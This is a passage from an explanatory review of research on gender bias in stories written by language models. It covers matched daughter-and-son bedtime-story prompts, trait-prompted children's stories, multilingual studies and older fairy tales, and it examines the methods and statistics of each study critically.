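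These pairs are better evidence than Huang and colleagues had, but they are not a true experiment, because GPT-3 determined the gender itself, sometimes after writing part of the continuation. If the text had already placed the character in a barracks, for example, that setting may have led GPT-3 to write "he". Only a prompt that fixes the gender in advance can rule this out.

Lucy and Bamman also tested whether a prompt could counteract the pattern. When the prompt showed the character doing something powerful, the rest of the description was not noticeably more powerful. Even with these prompts, characters who weren't male scored lower on power, on average, than male characters in general. Prompts with verbs of thinking, such as "interpret", worked better and raised the scores for intellect. Stories prompted with family stayed on that topic longer if the main character was a woman, and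 stories prompted with politics stayed on that topic longer if the main character was a man.

Lucy and Bamman counted topics and scored the verbs and adjectives that the text attached to each character. These methods don't measure motives and would miss a reason that a story only implied. Their study makes it more likely that some of the differences in GPT-2's stories would remain in a fairer comparison, but it can't show that the differences in motive would.

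### GPT-3.5 and the writers of Reddit

In 2024, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz made a much larger comparison. They used 272,600 stories that Reddit users had written in response to about 97,000 prompts. These prompts were much livelier than the titles given to GPT-2. In one, the moon turns out to be an egg and starts to hatch. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period, write 206,226 stories of about 500 words each from the same prompts. They told it to write for Reddit and to try to get users to like and upvote the story.

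Each protagonist received scores for valence, arousal, appearance, intellect, power and dominance. Dominance is close to power but comes from a different lexicon, and ranges from feeling controlled to feeling in control. In stories by both GPT-3.5 and people, female protagonists had higher valence, lower arousal and lower dominance than male ones, and more of the words about them concerned appearance.

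The table gives the average scores from COMET's inferences. Zero is the average for all the stories by both kinds of writer. Each gap is the women's published average minus the men's, and does not appear in the paper.

| | People: women | People: men | Gap | GPT-3.5: women | GPT-3.5: men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.38 | −0.43 | +0.05 | 0.47 | 0.34 | +0.13 |
| Arousal | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.37 | −0.24 | −0.13 |
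| Dominance | −0.53 | −0.47 | −0.06 | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.45 | −0.38 | −0.07 | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.14 | −0.13 | −0.33 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

All twelve gaps are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman from GPT-3.5's stories will have a higher valence score than a randomly chosen man about 55 times in 100, compared with 51 in the human stories. The largest gap is in appearance, where the woman would score higher only 57 times in 100 for GPT-3.5 and 54 for people. Nobody could detect such small differences by reading a handful of stories, but they are statistically significant because there are so many stories.

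Women were calmer than men, with lower arousal scores, in stories by both kinds of writer. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that men in GPT-2's stories reacted more strongly to other people, but not the idea that fiction portrays women as more excitable. Women's higher valence fits the stereotype better, since the stereotype associates women with happiness as well as sadness. It could also reflect the pressure on women to be pleasant, but a valence score can't distinguish a cheerful character from one who is only being agreeable.

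GPT-2's protagonists had shown no such difference in their own valence or arousal. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the later study had many times more stories and could detect smaller gaps. It also averaged words about a character's traits together with words about feelings.

### Inferred traits and the words on the page

The differences in valence, arousal, dominance and appearance held up when the researchers scored the stories' own verbs and adjectives instead of COMET's inferences.

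Results for intellect differed between studies. Huang and colleagues found that men scored higher in both GPT-2's stories and the human ones. Lucy and Bamman found that women usually scored higher in both GPT-3's stories and the books, but the difference was no longer significant when they paired the stories. In the Reddit comparison, men scored only slightly higher, and Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz don't list intellect among the differences that remained when they used the stories' own words.

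An example from the Reddit stories suggests why the method matters so much. A time traveller called Professor Davis Muhammad steps out of an alley and is baffled by a crowd staring at their phones. The words attached to him in the text include "came", "stepped" and "flabbergasted", which don't indicate intelligence. COMET's list for the same passage includes "intelligent", "smart", "skilled" and "educated", which it presumably inferred from his job or his knowledge of old telephones, much as a reader would.

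If more of the men in stories are professors, COMET will infer more intellect in men even when the narration never calls them clever. A count of explicit words might instead show more intellect in women, for instance if writers feel a need to state that a woman is clever but take it for granted in a man. No one has tested that explanation. The scores could also differ because Lucy and Bamman trained their own word vectors on novels and GPT-3's stories, while the other two teams used ready-made ones.

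Of the common claims about how generated stories portray men and women, the best supported is that they dwell more on women's appearance. This held for three models, with and without COMET, and for stories with identical openings. The claim that they portray men as more intelligent has the least support.

### Whether models exaggerate what people write

A model *amplifies* a bias if the difference between men and women is wider in its writing than in comparable human writing. All six gaps in the table are wider for GPT-3.5 than for people, and the gap in valence is more than twice as wide. GPT-3.5's scores also vary less from story to story, so its valence gap is nearly four times the human one relative to the usual variation within each group, although both are small.

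That looks like amplification, but it may have other causes. The published averages are rounded to two decimal places, and rounding alone could account for the difference in dominance. More importantly, when a prompt was about a woman, GPT-3.5 usually wrote about a woman, whereas people changed the protagonist's gender more often. GPT-3.5's female protagonists are therefore more likely to come from prompts that someone had written with a woman in mind. If those prompts lend themselves to gentler or more glamorous stories, they will widen the gap between GPT-3.5's male and female protagonists even if the model treats men and women alike.

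People also wrote mostly in the first person, so their gendered stories are an unusual minority. The software that assigns genders may well make more mistakes with the longer human stories, and mistaking men for women or women for men would make the human gap look smaller than it is. Somebody could run a fairer test on the public data by comparing the gaps within each prompt and keeping only prompts that leave the gender open.

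GPT-3.5 made nearly everyone confident and cheerful, but it made men slightly more powerful than women, and this gap was wider than in the human stories. Its women still scored 0.24 for power, far above the −0.38 of the men in the human stories, and they attracted fewer words about appearance than those men did. Whether GPT-3.5's stories are an improvement therefore depends on whether the reader cares more about how women compare with men or about how powerful the women are.

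For GPT-2, part of the amplification may come from a setting. Language models have a control called *temperature* that determines how strongly they favour likely words. At a temperature of 1 the model picks words in proportion to their probability, and at lower temperatures it picks the likeliest words more often than that. With two options, a temperature of T changes the odds as follows:

> new odds = (original odds)^(1/T)

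Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. If GPT-2 had learned to choose men exactly as often as the human writers did (4,231 to 3,127, or about 1.35 to 1), this setting would raise the odds to about 1.54 to 1 and the share of male protagonists from 57.5 to 60.6 per cent. That is about half of the distance to the 63.5 per cent in GPT-2's stories. The calculation is rough because it treats gender as a single choice with the same odds for every title, but it shows that a model can exaggerate a pattern it has learned accurately. The same could happen with motives. Temperature is unlikely to explain much of GPT-3.5's wider gaps, since it was set to 0.95 for that model.

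Other comparisons with human writing found no amplification of gender differences. Lucy and Bamman compared GPT-3's stories with passages from the original books that began with the same sentences. Characters in the books had more power and intellect overall, but the differences between men and women were about the same size in both. Topics associated with women or men in the books were mostly associated with the same gender in GPT-3's stories, with a correlation of 0.84.

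Beguš (2023), in *Experimental Narratives*, found less gender bias in language models' stories than in people's. She asked 250 American crowdworkers to continue a story in which someone creates an artificial human and someone falls in love with it, and collected 80 stories from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using the same prompts. The prompts are based on the Pygmalion myth, which traditionally has a male genius who carves a statue of a perfect woman and falls in love with it. The creator was a woman in about 10 per cent of the human stories, compared with 21 of the 40 stories by GPT-4.

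Beguš suggests that the difference could come from the training used to align newer models with human values. Her study is small, uses one unusual plot and compares the roles women get, not their motives. Its results also can't be generalized to all newer models, since Finkley and colleagues found female animals in 2.2 per cent of stories by six recent models, against 13.4 per cent of stories by people.

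The human writers in these studies also differ widely. They include crowdworkers summarising daily life in five sentences, Reddit hobbyists, and novelists, some of them Pulitzer Prize winners. A model could easily exaggerate the stereotypes in one group's stories and soften those in another's. The evidence supports fairly narrow conclusions. GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 probably widened some gender differences in portrayal compared with amateur writers, GPT-3 did not noticeably widen them compared with published fiction, and GPT-4 gave women more adventurous roles than crowdworkers did in at least one kind of story.

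### Motives in the stories of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis of inferred motives on a model released in 2025 or 2026. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, still presents Huang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 as its example of the method. The bedtime-story study by Muthukumarana and colleagues, from November 2026, counts words about agency and communion but doesn't infer why characters act. Better results on standard bias tests couldn't replace this analysis, because earlier work cited by Muthukumarana and colleagues found no significant correlation between such tests and measures of bias in longer writing, including bedtime stories.

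In one of two smaller studies, *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for stories about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person" who was buying a car, getting through college, applying for jobs or just having experiences. They collected 40 stories for each and noted the main character's goals. Because the prompts fixed both the gender and the situation, the study avoids the problem of comparing characters in different situations, such as camping and a wedding.

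The men's goals often concerned career success and leadership, such as getting a job or overcoming unemployment. The women's goals also often concerned achievement, such as doing well in environmental science or being the first in the family to go to college. Non-binary characters wanted to promote inclusion or express who they were, even in stories about buying a car. Gaba and colleagues summarise the pattern as careers and assertiveness for men and growth and emotions for women, but the goals themselves differ less sharply than that. The counts are also small, with the most common male goals appearing in six stories each. There is little sign here of the body, sex and family motives that COMET inferred for GPT-2's women, although prompts about college and job applications would be unlikely to elicit them.

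The gap looks much wider in McKenna and Tshuma's *Insidious by Design* (2026). Between September 2025 and February 2026, they had ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot complete 96 stories about characters with South African names. Half began with the character getting out of bed, and half with the character collecting a school-leaving certificate. They read the results closely and concluded that men had plans and institutional futures, while women had feelings and obligations to other people. Jacobus, for example, lies in bed and imagines running his own company in ten years. Jean, whose name could belong to a man or a woman, does very well in her exams and wants to offer free workshops on managing money.

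Jean's workshops are a plan, though a communal one. The contrast is close to the one between GPT-2's men and women, and it comes from models that people were using recently. But McKenna and Tshuma present it as exploratory and give no counts, and only three of the twelve names were clearly female. Their most striking comparison is between Schalk, who has a scholarship to study engineering and a schedule for the year, and Nompilo, who feels a weight in her chest and has a text message from a former lover. Schalk's story seems to have begun with the certificate, which leads naturally to plans, and Nompilo's with getting out of bed. The two names differ in race as well as gender. In the same study, Schalk, a white man, has a schedule, while Mthokozisi, a man with a Zulu name, has a notebook full of goals "that sometimes felt impossibly big".

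## Stories written for a daughter and for a son

Suppose a father asks a chatbot for a bedtime story for his daughter, then changes "daughter" to "son" and asks again. He doesn't mention what either child enjoys or what the story should be about. If the model writes many stories for each request and the two sets differ by more than chance, the changed word must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

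Sorting finished stories by the hero's gender can't support that conclusion, because the plot may have influenced which gender the model gave the hero. Matched prompts like these two avoid this problem because the researcher sets the child's gender before the model writes the story.

Differences between stories written for a son and for a daughter do not necessarily reflect differences between male and female characters. The word "son" may lead a model to write more stories about dragons, which contain more words about courage, without making a boy braver than a girl in the same dragon story. The word also describes the listening child, and the hero may be a girl, a boy or a fox.

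### An experiment with 16 models

Muthukumarana and colleagues used 16 models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Claude. In each prompt, a narrator such as a mother, an uncle or a family doctor mentions the family's country of origin and asks for a story of 100 to 200 words. The researchers used every combination of model, country, narrator and child, and repeated each one five times:

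> 16 models × 35 countries × 12 narrators × 2 children × 5 repeats = 67,200 stories

The prompt template has a blank for the child's gender before the word "child", so the wording may have been closer to "my female child" than to "my daughter". Few parents would write that, and such wording may draw more attention to gender than an ordinary request does.

The researchers had 62,873 stories left after removing refusals, empty answers and other failures. Removing stories can distort a matched comparison if it affects one group more than the other. Most of the missing stories probably came from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, which had so few usable stories that they left it out of several analyses.

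They then counted words from published dictionaries of agency and communion, skipping negated words, such as "brave" in "not brave". The counts cover the whole story, so words about a grandmother's kindness or a wolf's cunning count as much as words about the hero.

### The log-rate ratio and the alignment score

Per 1,000 words, the stories for daughters contained 32.14 agency words and 49.33 communion words. The stories for sons contained 34.88 and 46.00. To compare the two groups, the researchers used the *log-rate ratio* G, which is the natural logarithm of one rate divided by the other:

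> G = ln(rate in sons' stories / rate in daughters' stories)
>
> agency: ln(34.88 / 32.14) = ln(1.085) = 0.082
>
> communion: ln(46.00 / 49.33) = ln(0.932) = −0.070

A positive G means that sons' stories use such words more often, and zero means no difference. Taking the logarithm makes opposite changes equal in size, so that a doubling is 0.69 and a halving is −0.69. It also allows the researchers to combine the two results by subtraction:

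> alignment = G(agency) − G(communion) = 0.082 − (−0.070) = 0.152

Muthukumarana and colleagues call this score *recipient stereotype alignment*. A positive score means the balance shifts towards agency when the child is a son. They estimated each G by comparing only stories that shared a model, a narrator and a country, which changes the communion figure to −0.069 and gives their published score of 0.151.

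Expressed as a ratio, the score is about 65 agency words per 100 communion words in daughters' stories and about 76 in sons' stories, which is 16 per cent more.

The difference is too small for a parent to notice in a single story. The published totals imply an average length of about 186 words, so a story written for a son has on average about 0.5 more agency words and 0.6 fewer communion words than one written for a daughter.

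Chance is still a very unlikely explanation, because there are so many stories. The researchers shuffled the "daughter" and "son" labels 2,000 times among stories with the same model, narrator and country, and recalculated the score each time. The shuffled labels almost never gave a score as far from zero as the real labels did, whereas they often would have if the child's gender made no difference.

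### Friendly stories and assertive ones

A second set of dictionaries covers the same topics in narrower categories. The percentages below come from comparisons within each model, narrator and country, so they can differ slightly from percentages calculated directly from the two rates.

| Words about | Daughters' stories, per 1,000 words | Sons' stories, per 1,000 words | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
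| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The career result looks large, but it rests on only 320 career words in the whole collection, about one in every 196 stories. The career list has eight words, and three of the models never used any of them.

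The rows for sociability and morality help explain the fall in communion. Sons' stories have slightly more words about being good, but many fewer about being friendly. Words about being unfriendly are also rarer, by about 17 per cent. Daughters' stories therefore seem to be more about how people get along, whether well or badly.

Words for immorality are 19 per cent more common in stories written for sons than in those written for daughters. This could be because sons' stories have more villains, or more heroes who do wrong and learn from it, but a word count can't distinguish between the two.

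### Differences between models, repeats and narrators

The alignment score was positive for all 15 models with enough stories, and for 14 of them it remained significant after a correction for testing several scores. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose score of 0.025 was within the margin of error of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 0.402, so the ratio of agency to communion words was about 49 per cent higher in its stories for sons than in those for daughters. It was also one of the more capable models in the group, so greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

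Two models can have similar scores for different reasons. GPT-4.1 used agency words about equally often for daughters and sons (a difference of 0.009) but used fewer communion words for sons (−0.066). Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons (0.096) and used communion words about equally often for both (0.002). Subtracting the communion difference from the agency difference gives 0.075 for GPT-4.1 and 0.094 for Gemma. These scores alone don't show that GPT-4.1 makes sons' stories less warm, while Gemma makes daughters' stories less bold.

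The number of agency words in a story depends more on the model that writes it than on the child's gender. In stories for daughters, Gemma 3 12B used 45.55 agency words per 1,000, and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used 16.88. On average, Gemma's stories for daughters contain more agency words than most other models' stories for sons, but fewer than Gemma's own stories for sons.

The five repeats, each with up to 840 stories per model, show how much a result can vary by chance. GPT-4.1's alignment scores were about 0.11, 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10, and its agency gap was sometimes slightly positive and sometimes slightly negative. All 15 models had positive alignment scores in all five repeats, so the overall direction is reliable. But if the same model can score either 0.02 or 0.11 with 840 stories, a study with a few dozen stories can give only a very rough estimate of how large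 the gap is.

Because a model might write different stories for a mother than for a father, the researchers also compared four pairs of narrators: mother and father, grandmother and grandfather, older sister and older brother, and aunt and uncle. Sons' stories had 7.5 per cent more agency words than daughters' stories with female narrators, and 9.6 per cent more with male narrators. The communion gap was 6.1 per cent with female narrators and 8.1 per cent with male narrators. Neither gap differed by a statistically significant amount between female and male narrators.

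The narrator's gender had a clearer effect on sociability. Friendly words were 11 per cent rarer in stories for sons than in stories for daughters when the narrator was a woman, and 18 per cent rarer when the narrator was a man. The models thus seem to associate friendliness least with stories a man tells a boy.

The general pattern also appeared with all 35 countries, though its size varied. The agency gap ranged from 0.004 for families from the Philippines to 0.152 for families from Iran. Some combinations of model and country showed the opposite pattern. These figures describe how the models respond to a country's name, not how people in that country tell stories.

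### Whether readers notice what the dictionaries count

Dictionary-based counts include individual words such as "brave" and "decided" but don't capture what they mean together. Three human judges therefore read 50 pairs of stories to check whether the counts matched what people see in them. Each pair had one story for a daughter and one for a son, from the same model, narrator and country. The judges were asked to consider the whole story, including the characters' actions and the overall message, and say which of the two had more agency, communion, ability, career emphasis and family emphasis.

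The judges mostly agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was between 0.76 and 0.80 for everything except career. Agreement on career was higher, but only 13 pairs gave them anything to judge.

The word counts matched these judgements well for communion and badly for everything else:

| Quality | Rank correlation between word counts and judges |
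|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

With only 50 pairs, the last three can't be distinguished from zero. Part of the problem is that the stories are so short. If a story has about six agency words, two stories will typically differ by three or four just by chance. But communion counts are almost as noisy, and they matched the judges' impressions much better. A more likely reason is that stories often show agency through what a character does. A girl who climbs out of her window at midnight to follow a fox shows initiative, but the sentence may not contain any words from the agency dictionary.

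This weakens the result for agency more than the one for communion. The models clearly use more agency words in stories for sons, but it is much less certain that the characters in those stories take more initiative. Muthukumarana and colleagues report how well the word counts agreed with the judges, but not whether the judges found more agency in the sons' stories on average, which would have been a more direct test.

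The researchers also gave the same 50 pairs and criteria to a language model that they call GPT Astra-6. Its agreement with the human judges' median scores was only 0.18 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The three judges were all young Sinhala speakers with engineering backgrounds, so the model may have disagreed with them partly because other people would too. Still, the result gives little reason to let a model score thousands of such stories unsupervised.

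### Swapping the child's gender inside a model

The study also looked for the mechanism. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer represents every piece of text as a list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers examined three of the 28 layers in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. A simple classifier given the activations at the end of the prompt correctly identified the child as a daughter or a son at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

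It is unsurprising that the model's activations contain the child's gender, because the prompt states it. But a model can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. To test for an effect, the researchers replaced the activations from a son prompt with those from the matching daughter prompt, then let the model write the story. They also did the reverse. If those activations affected the wording, a son's story should have become more like a daughter's. For comparison, they made random changes of the same size to the activations.

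This model's unmodified stories had a large gap, with 4.83 more agency words and 8.99 fewer communion words per 1,000 in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. The swaps did not reliably reduce the gap. None of the 12 comparisons between a swap and a random change was significant after correction. In the comparison closest to significance, giving a daughter prompt the activations of a son prompt slightly raised communion, although it was expected to lower it.

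The experiment therefore gives no evidence that these activations cause the difference, but it is a fairly weak test. The swap changed only one layer at one position in the prompt, so the model could still use the earlier words, including the one that gives the child's gender, as it generated each new word.

### The protagonist's own attributes

The counts cover every character, so they can't show how the models portray girls and boys. Suppose the hero's gender matches the child's in 80 per cent of stories and only the hero's gender affects the wording. Heroines would then lead 80 per cent of daughters' stories and 20 per cent of sons' stories, with male heroes leading the rest, and the measured gap would be only 60 per cent of the real gap between male and female heroes. The measured gap could also be larger than the real one if the extra assertiveness in sons' stories comes from other characters,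 such as dragons.

*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) examined the protagonists of 5,531 bedtime stories written by GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. In each prompt, a mother, father or parent asked for a story for a daughter, a son or a "child". Some prompts also gave the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Two people listed the protagonist's attributes for 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o listed them for the rest.

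Stories for girls had 55 per cent more appearance-related attributes. The abstract gives this figure for stories with a girl as the protagonist, but the conclusion gives it for stories written for girls, which aren't necessarily the same stories. The conclusion is probably right, because the prompts specified only the listener. Physical traits made up about 13 per cent of all attributes, so even protagonists in stories for girls had mostly other kinds. Still, the result adds three models to the evidence that generated stories focus more on the looks of female characters, or at least of characters in stories meant for girls.

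The attributes most associated with daughters included "hair", "gentle", "imaginative" and "loving". Those most associated with sons included "young", "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". Each association is very weak, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.14, so many heroes in stories for one gender have attributes associated with the other.

The prompts for a "child" show which group departs from what the models write by default. The figures below cover the stories' settings, their characters' wealth, and how similar the stories in each group are to one another.

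| | Daughter | Child | Son |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magical or imaginary setting | 20.4% | 17.9% | 15.0% |
| Mountain setting | 19.4% | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| Wealthy characters | 7.8% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Average similarity between stories | 52% | 48% | 48% |

The neutral stories fall between the other two groups in their settings, but they resemble the sons' stories in wealth and similarity. The wealth in the daughters' stories probably belongs to princesses. Daughters' stories were also the most similar to one another in each of the three models, which suggests that "daughter" narrows the range of plots a little more than "son" does. Rooein and colleagues don't test these differences for significance, and their table of settings contains at least one copying error, because the rows for fathers and for Hindu families are identical.

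They also trained a classifier to guess from the text whether a story was for a daughter, a son or a child, after removing the words "girl", "boy" and "child". It was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for always giving the most common answer. For GPT-4o's stories alone, it was right 66 per cent of the time. However, if the stories still contained names such as Lily, the classifier may have learned little more than which names belong to girls.

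### Eight languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from stories in English. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had three small open models write 349,920 stories in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. In the prompt, a parent gives their nationality, religion and social class and asks for a story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. Native speakers adapted the prompt to each language.

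Another model, Qwen3 14B, listed the adjectives that described each protagonist. Two annotators checked 800 stories, 100 in each language, using translation tools for the languages they didn't know. They found at least partial support in the text for 86 per cent of the listed traits. The researchers compared girls' and boys' stories with essentially the same log ratio that Muthukumarana and colleagues used.

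The two larger models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, used communal adjectives more for girls than for boys in every language. Qwen used words about intellect, such as "wise" and "clever", more for boys, especially in Arabic and Russian, while Llama did the same with words about agency, such as "adventurous" and "resourceful", especially in Japanese and Spanish. Ouyang and colleagues publish these scores only as plots, so the size of the differences is hard to compare with the results in English.

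The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored near zero throughout. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary, since a model that uses the same few words for nearly every hero can't describe girls and boys very differently. A score near zero can therefore result from poor writing as well as from fairness.

A model's pattern in English also doesn't reliably carry over to other languages. Qwen's pattern was similar in most of them, but Llama 3.1 8B's was very different in several and nearly reversed in some. Llama's adjectives for girls and boys also differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in the languages without it. Qwen's did not, so grammatical gender alone can't explain the difference. The Swahili results are the least reliable, because only 49 per cent of the stories requested in Swahili passed an automatic language check.

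The most consistent finding across the three studies is that stories for girls contain more warmth than stories for boys. This difference appears in most of the models and in all the languages, and warmth is the only quality for which word counts matched human judgement. Depending on the model, stories for boys may contain more agency, more intellect, or little more of anything.

### Girls and boys in older fairy tales

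Language models learned from human stories, including very old ones. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues, 2023) analysed 278 fairy tales, including some by the Brothers Grimm and Hans Christian Andersen. The researchers used software to extract what each character did and what others did to that character, rather than counting descriptive words. Of the 33,577 events they found, 69 per cent belonged to male characters.

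They compared men and women using *odds ratios*. For a type of event such as killing, the odds for men are the number of men's events that are killings divided by the number that aren't. The odds ratio is this figure divided by the odds for women, so it isn't distorted by there being more events involving men. About a quarter of event types differed significantly by gender, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance.

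Many of the differences are what a reader would expect. Women did more grooming, cleaning, cooking and textile work, while men had more successes, failures and fights. The odds of being the person someone marries, rather than the one who marries them, were 2.9 times as high for women as for men. Counting words about family would miss this difference because it would treat both roles the same way.

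Two results went against the stereotype. Men were more likely than women to help others, often a parent or someone on a quest. Women were 6.8 times as likely as men to defy authority, the largest difference for anything more common among women. Many tales about girls begin with a daughter who disobeys her parents, as in the Native American story "Leelinau: The Lost Daughter".

A character who disobeys is clearly showing agency, even if the story uses no flattering adjectives. This may be one reason why counts of agency words agreed so poorly with the judges of the bedtime stories. The tales also show that the difference between girls' and boys' stories is not new. But Toro Isaza and colleagues counted events, while the studies of generated stories counted words, so the results can't show whether models have made the difference larger or smaller.

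Men and women were about equally likely to gain or possess something, but what happened to them just before that often differed. None of the studies described here analyzed the order of events in stories written for daughters and sons, although this would reveal more about why the characters act than counting words does.

### Why short bias tests are not a substitute

Developers already have much quicker tests for gender bias than generating and analysing tens of thousands of stories. A typical one gives the model a fragment such as "Nurse is" and measures whether the next word is more likely to be male or female. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether such a test predicts bias in longer writing.

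The researchers tested nine models on 40 occupations. In the long version of the test, they asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, for example, a nurse or an accountant, and recorded the child's gender. They also asked for short profiles of imaginary product users and for exercises for people learning English.

They scored each task in three ways. *Skew* is the average share of male answers minus the average share of female ones. *Neutrality* is the absolute difference between those shares for each job, averaged over all jobs. *Stereotype* measures how closely the answers match the more common gender in each job. A model that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man would have a skew of 0 over those two jobs, which looks perfectly fair, but a neutrality score of 1, the worst possible.

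Scores on the short test did not correlate significantly with scores on the longer tasks. Choosing the model that looked least biased on the short test was no better than choosing at random. For example, in an earlier version of the study with the same title (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), the middle of three sizes of Llama 2 was the least biased on all three short tests, but on only one of the three measures in bedtime stories.

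With only nine models, a correlation has to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so Lum and colleagues could have missed a moderate relationship. They also measured which jobs each gender got, not how warm or assertive the stories were. Even so, a developer who relies on the short test is assuming a connection that nobody has demonstrated. The longer tasks did not predict one another either, so a model that gives girls and boys the same jobs in bedtime stories may still give them different ones in English exercises.

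## Which gender a model chooses for a given trait

If a parent asks for a story about a caring child without mentioning a son or a daughter, the model has to make the child a girl or a boy. Researchers can therefore reverse the matched-prompt experiment by specifying a trait, or giving no hint of gender at all, and recording which gender the character has.

### Children's stories with a trait in the prompt

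Masoudian and colleagues collected 148,082 stories from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Every prompt asked for a story of one or two paragraphs in words a three-year-old would understand. Some prompts also included one, two or six attributes from a list of 28. Twelve of these are stereotypically feminine, such as "caring" and "over-emotional", twelve are stereotypically masculine, such as "aggressive" and "emotionally suppressed", and four are neutral.

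The researchers then counted the gendered words in each story, including names, and calculated a gap:

> gap = male share of the gendered words − female share

The gap is 1 for a story with only male words, −1 for a story with only female words, and 0 for an even split. GPT-4o's average gap without a trait was 0.432, so about 72 per cent of the gendered words were male. Adding one feminine trait lowered the gap by 0.206, and adding one masculine trait raised it by 0.097. The table shows the resulting gaps.

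| Model | No trait | One feminine trait | One masculine trait | Masculine minus feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −0.057 | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.426 | 0.299 | 0.496 | 0.197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.386 | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.369 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | 0.339 | 0.523 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o | 0.432 | 0.226 | 0.529 | 0.303 |

Four of the five models used more male words than female ones even when the trait was feminine. In GPT-4o's stories, a feminine trait raised the female share from about 28 to 39 per cent. When the trait was masculine, the shift towards men was not statistically significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.217) or GPT-4o mini. So the evidence that feminine traits bring more female characters into these two models' stories is stronger than the evidence that masculine traits bring in more male ones.

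The comparison with the no-trait stories has a flaw, because only the prompts with traits specified that the story should be about humans. Without that instruction, a model may write about an animal such as a bear or a rabbit, and models make these animals male far more often than female. Some of the apparent effect of a feminine trait could therefore come from the change from animals to humans. The last column avoids this problem because both kinds of prompt it compares included the instruction.

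In that column the difference grows with the size of the model, from 0.034 to 0.369 in the DeepSeek family and from 0.184 to 0.303 between the two OpenAI models. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that larger models follow human stereotypes more closely. But readers gave the smallest model's stories only 3.0 out of 5 for expressing the requested trait, compared with 3.9 for the 70B version, and a model that ignores the word "caring" can't choose a girl because of it. The published averages for the smallest model are also inconsistent. The paper gives its overall gap with one trait as 0.175, although the gap is close to zero for both feminine and masculine traits, and there are too few stories with neutral traits to account for the difference.

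### Caring, aggressive and over-emotional characters

For individual traits, Masoudian and colleagues checked whether each story's gap between female and male words differed in the stereotyped direction from the same model's average for stories with no assigned trait. A story about a caring character fits the stereotype if its share of female words is above that average, and one about an aggressive character does if its share of male words is.

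| Trait | Stereotype | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 70B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | feminine | 78% | 72% | 69% |
| Empathetic | feminine | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | feminine | 75% | 88% | 66% |
| Over-emotional | feminine | 47% | 68% | 51% |
| Emotionally suppressed | masculine | 89% | 47% | 60% |
| Aggressive | masculine | 71% | 83% | 72% |

The researchers treat 50 per cent as the chance result, which is probably wrong for models that favour male characters. Suppose a model writes 72 stories with only male words and 28 with only female words. Its average gap is 0.44, so every male story lies above the average and every female story below it. A trait with no effect would then score 72 per cent if it were masculine and 28 per cent if it were feminine. Real stories often contain both sexes, so the right benchmark is less extreme, but nobody has calculated it.

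GPT-4o's 71 per cent for "aggressive" may therefore reflect no shift, and its 47 per cent for "over-emotional" could still reflect a real shift towards girls. Its results for caring, empathy and emotional suppression are high enough to be convincing with either benchmark. GPT-4o seems to reproduce the stereotype that "she is emotional, he is not" mostly through male characters who hold their feelings in. The 70B DeepSeek model shows the opposite pattern. There were only about 110 single-trait stories per model for each of these traits, so small differences between models mean little.

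Two feminine traits generally moved the gap further towards women than one did, two masculine traits moved it further towards men, and one of each roughly cancelled out. Pleasant masculine traits were the exception. Pairs of them, such as "leadership" and "strategic thinking", shifted the gap by an average of −0.10, towards women, while pairs of unpleasant masculine traits, such as "reckless" and "tyrannical", shifted it by +0.25, towards men. These models therefore associate men more with masculine faults than with masculine virtues. The "about humans" wording may explain why the figure for pleasant traits is negative, but it can't explain why it differs from the figure for unpleasant ones.

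### Which character has the trait

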